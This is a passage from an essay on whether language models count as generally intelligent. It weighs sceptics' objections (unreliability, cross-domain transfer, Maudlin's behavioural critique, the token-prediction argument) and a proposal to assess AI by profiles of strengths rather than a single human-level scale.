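According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a page about the essay on the philosophy site Daily Nous, the four also argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. Chollet holds the opposite view, that efficient learning is the core of intelligence. Someone who accepts premise 2 can side with either, because the premise requires a system to cope with unfamiliar problems but doesn't limit how much training it had beforehand.

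### What the sceptics require

Many sceptics start from the unreliability of language models. The Comment replies that people also have false memories and confidently assert things that aren't true. One reader of Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can say roughly which parts of her answer are likely to be wrong, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. On this view, general intelligence requires some sense of one's own limits, which MYCIN lacked in the cholera case. Laban's results support the complaint, since the same model could succeed or fail at the same request from one run to the next. They don't show that the model lacks the ability, and a person who solves a problem only on some days still gets some credit for it.

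Will Conner, another reader, proposes that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The Comment accepts that language models don't set themselves goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions. The comparison seems right for intelligence in the sense of premise 2, which doesn't mention wanting to solve the problem. Conner's first requirement, transfer across domains, is closer to the premise. On transfer, the lever experiment counts against models from 2025, and Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 counts in favour of a newer one.

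The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. His counterexample is a table of stored replies like Block's. He also argues by analogy with fruit. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, Maudlin thinks it is reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's answers but not from the same answers given by a machine that engineers built to produce them.

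Maudlin's point about evidence is sound, and it resembles Armstrong's worry about the school that prepared for the inspector. But it is a reason to look for better evidence, not to conclude that there is no intelligence to find. Engineers did not write the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture or store it in a table. Maudlin also requires that a machine produce its answers in a suitably humanlike way. This condition is stricter than carry-over to unfamiliar problems, and it would exclude a machine that solved every such problem by some other method.

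In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the workings of the human mind are still partly unknown, whereas people built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci holds that token prediction is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. On this view, to establish general intelligence, someone would have to show behaviour that token prediction can't account for.

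No machine could meet that condition, because a mechanism produces everything a machine does. By the same reasoning, a complete account of the brain would rule out human intelligence. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain why it gets a new proof right. Bergen acknowledges that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

### Whether there is one scale

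Some critics reject the question itself. The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes details of the *Nature* Comment but objects mainly to its question, and also to its moving from general intelligence to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as if they were the same. A reader of Daily Nous noticed a similar shift. The Comment starts from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and later excludes tasks that need a body.

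Seven researchers made a fuller case in *Science* in August 2026. Among them is José Hernández-Orallo, whose earlier measure separated how much a system can do from how general it is. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre to which one of the seven belongs, summarises their proposal. They reject the picture of a single ladder that leads up to human level and then past it, and want to replace comparison with people by three other questions:

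- Does a system have a suitable mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role?
- Does working with it make people more capable, or do they come to rely on it and lose skills?
- Is its use good for society as a whole, beyond the immediate benefit to one user?

They therefore set no requirement that a system must meet to count as "general". A model may write excellent programs but misread a grid, and whether that mix of abilities is good enough depends on the job.

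The Sokoban experiment shows the advantage of profiles. All five open models solved almost no levels from pictures, so a single score would rank them about the same. Further tests showed that one misread the board, three knew the rules but couldn't apply them to a board, and one didn't seem to know the rules. Training in reading boards helped the first model but not the only other model that received it, whose problem was with the rules.

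A profile of a system's strengths is less useful when nobody knows what the job will involve. An employer can check the profile against a written list of duties, but customers also ask for things that aren't on the list. To predict how the system will handle those requests, the employer needs evidence of how it handles other requests that nobody planned for.
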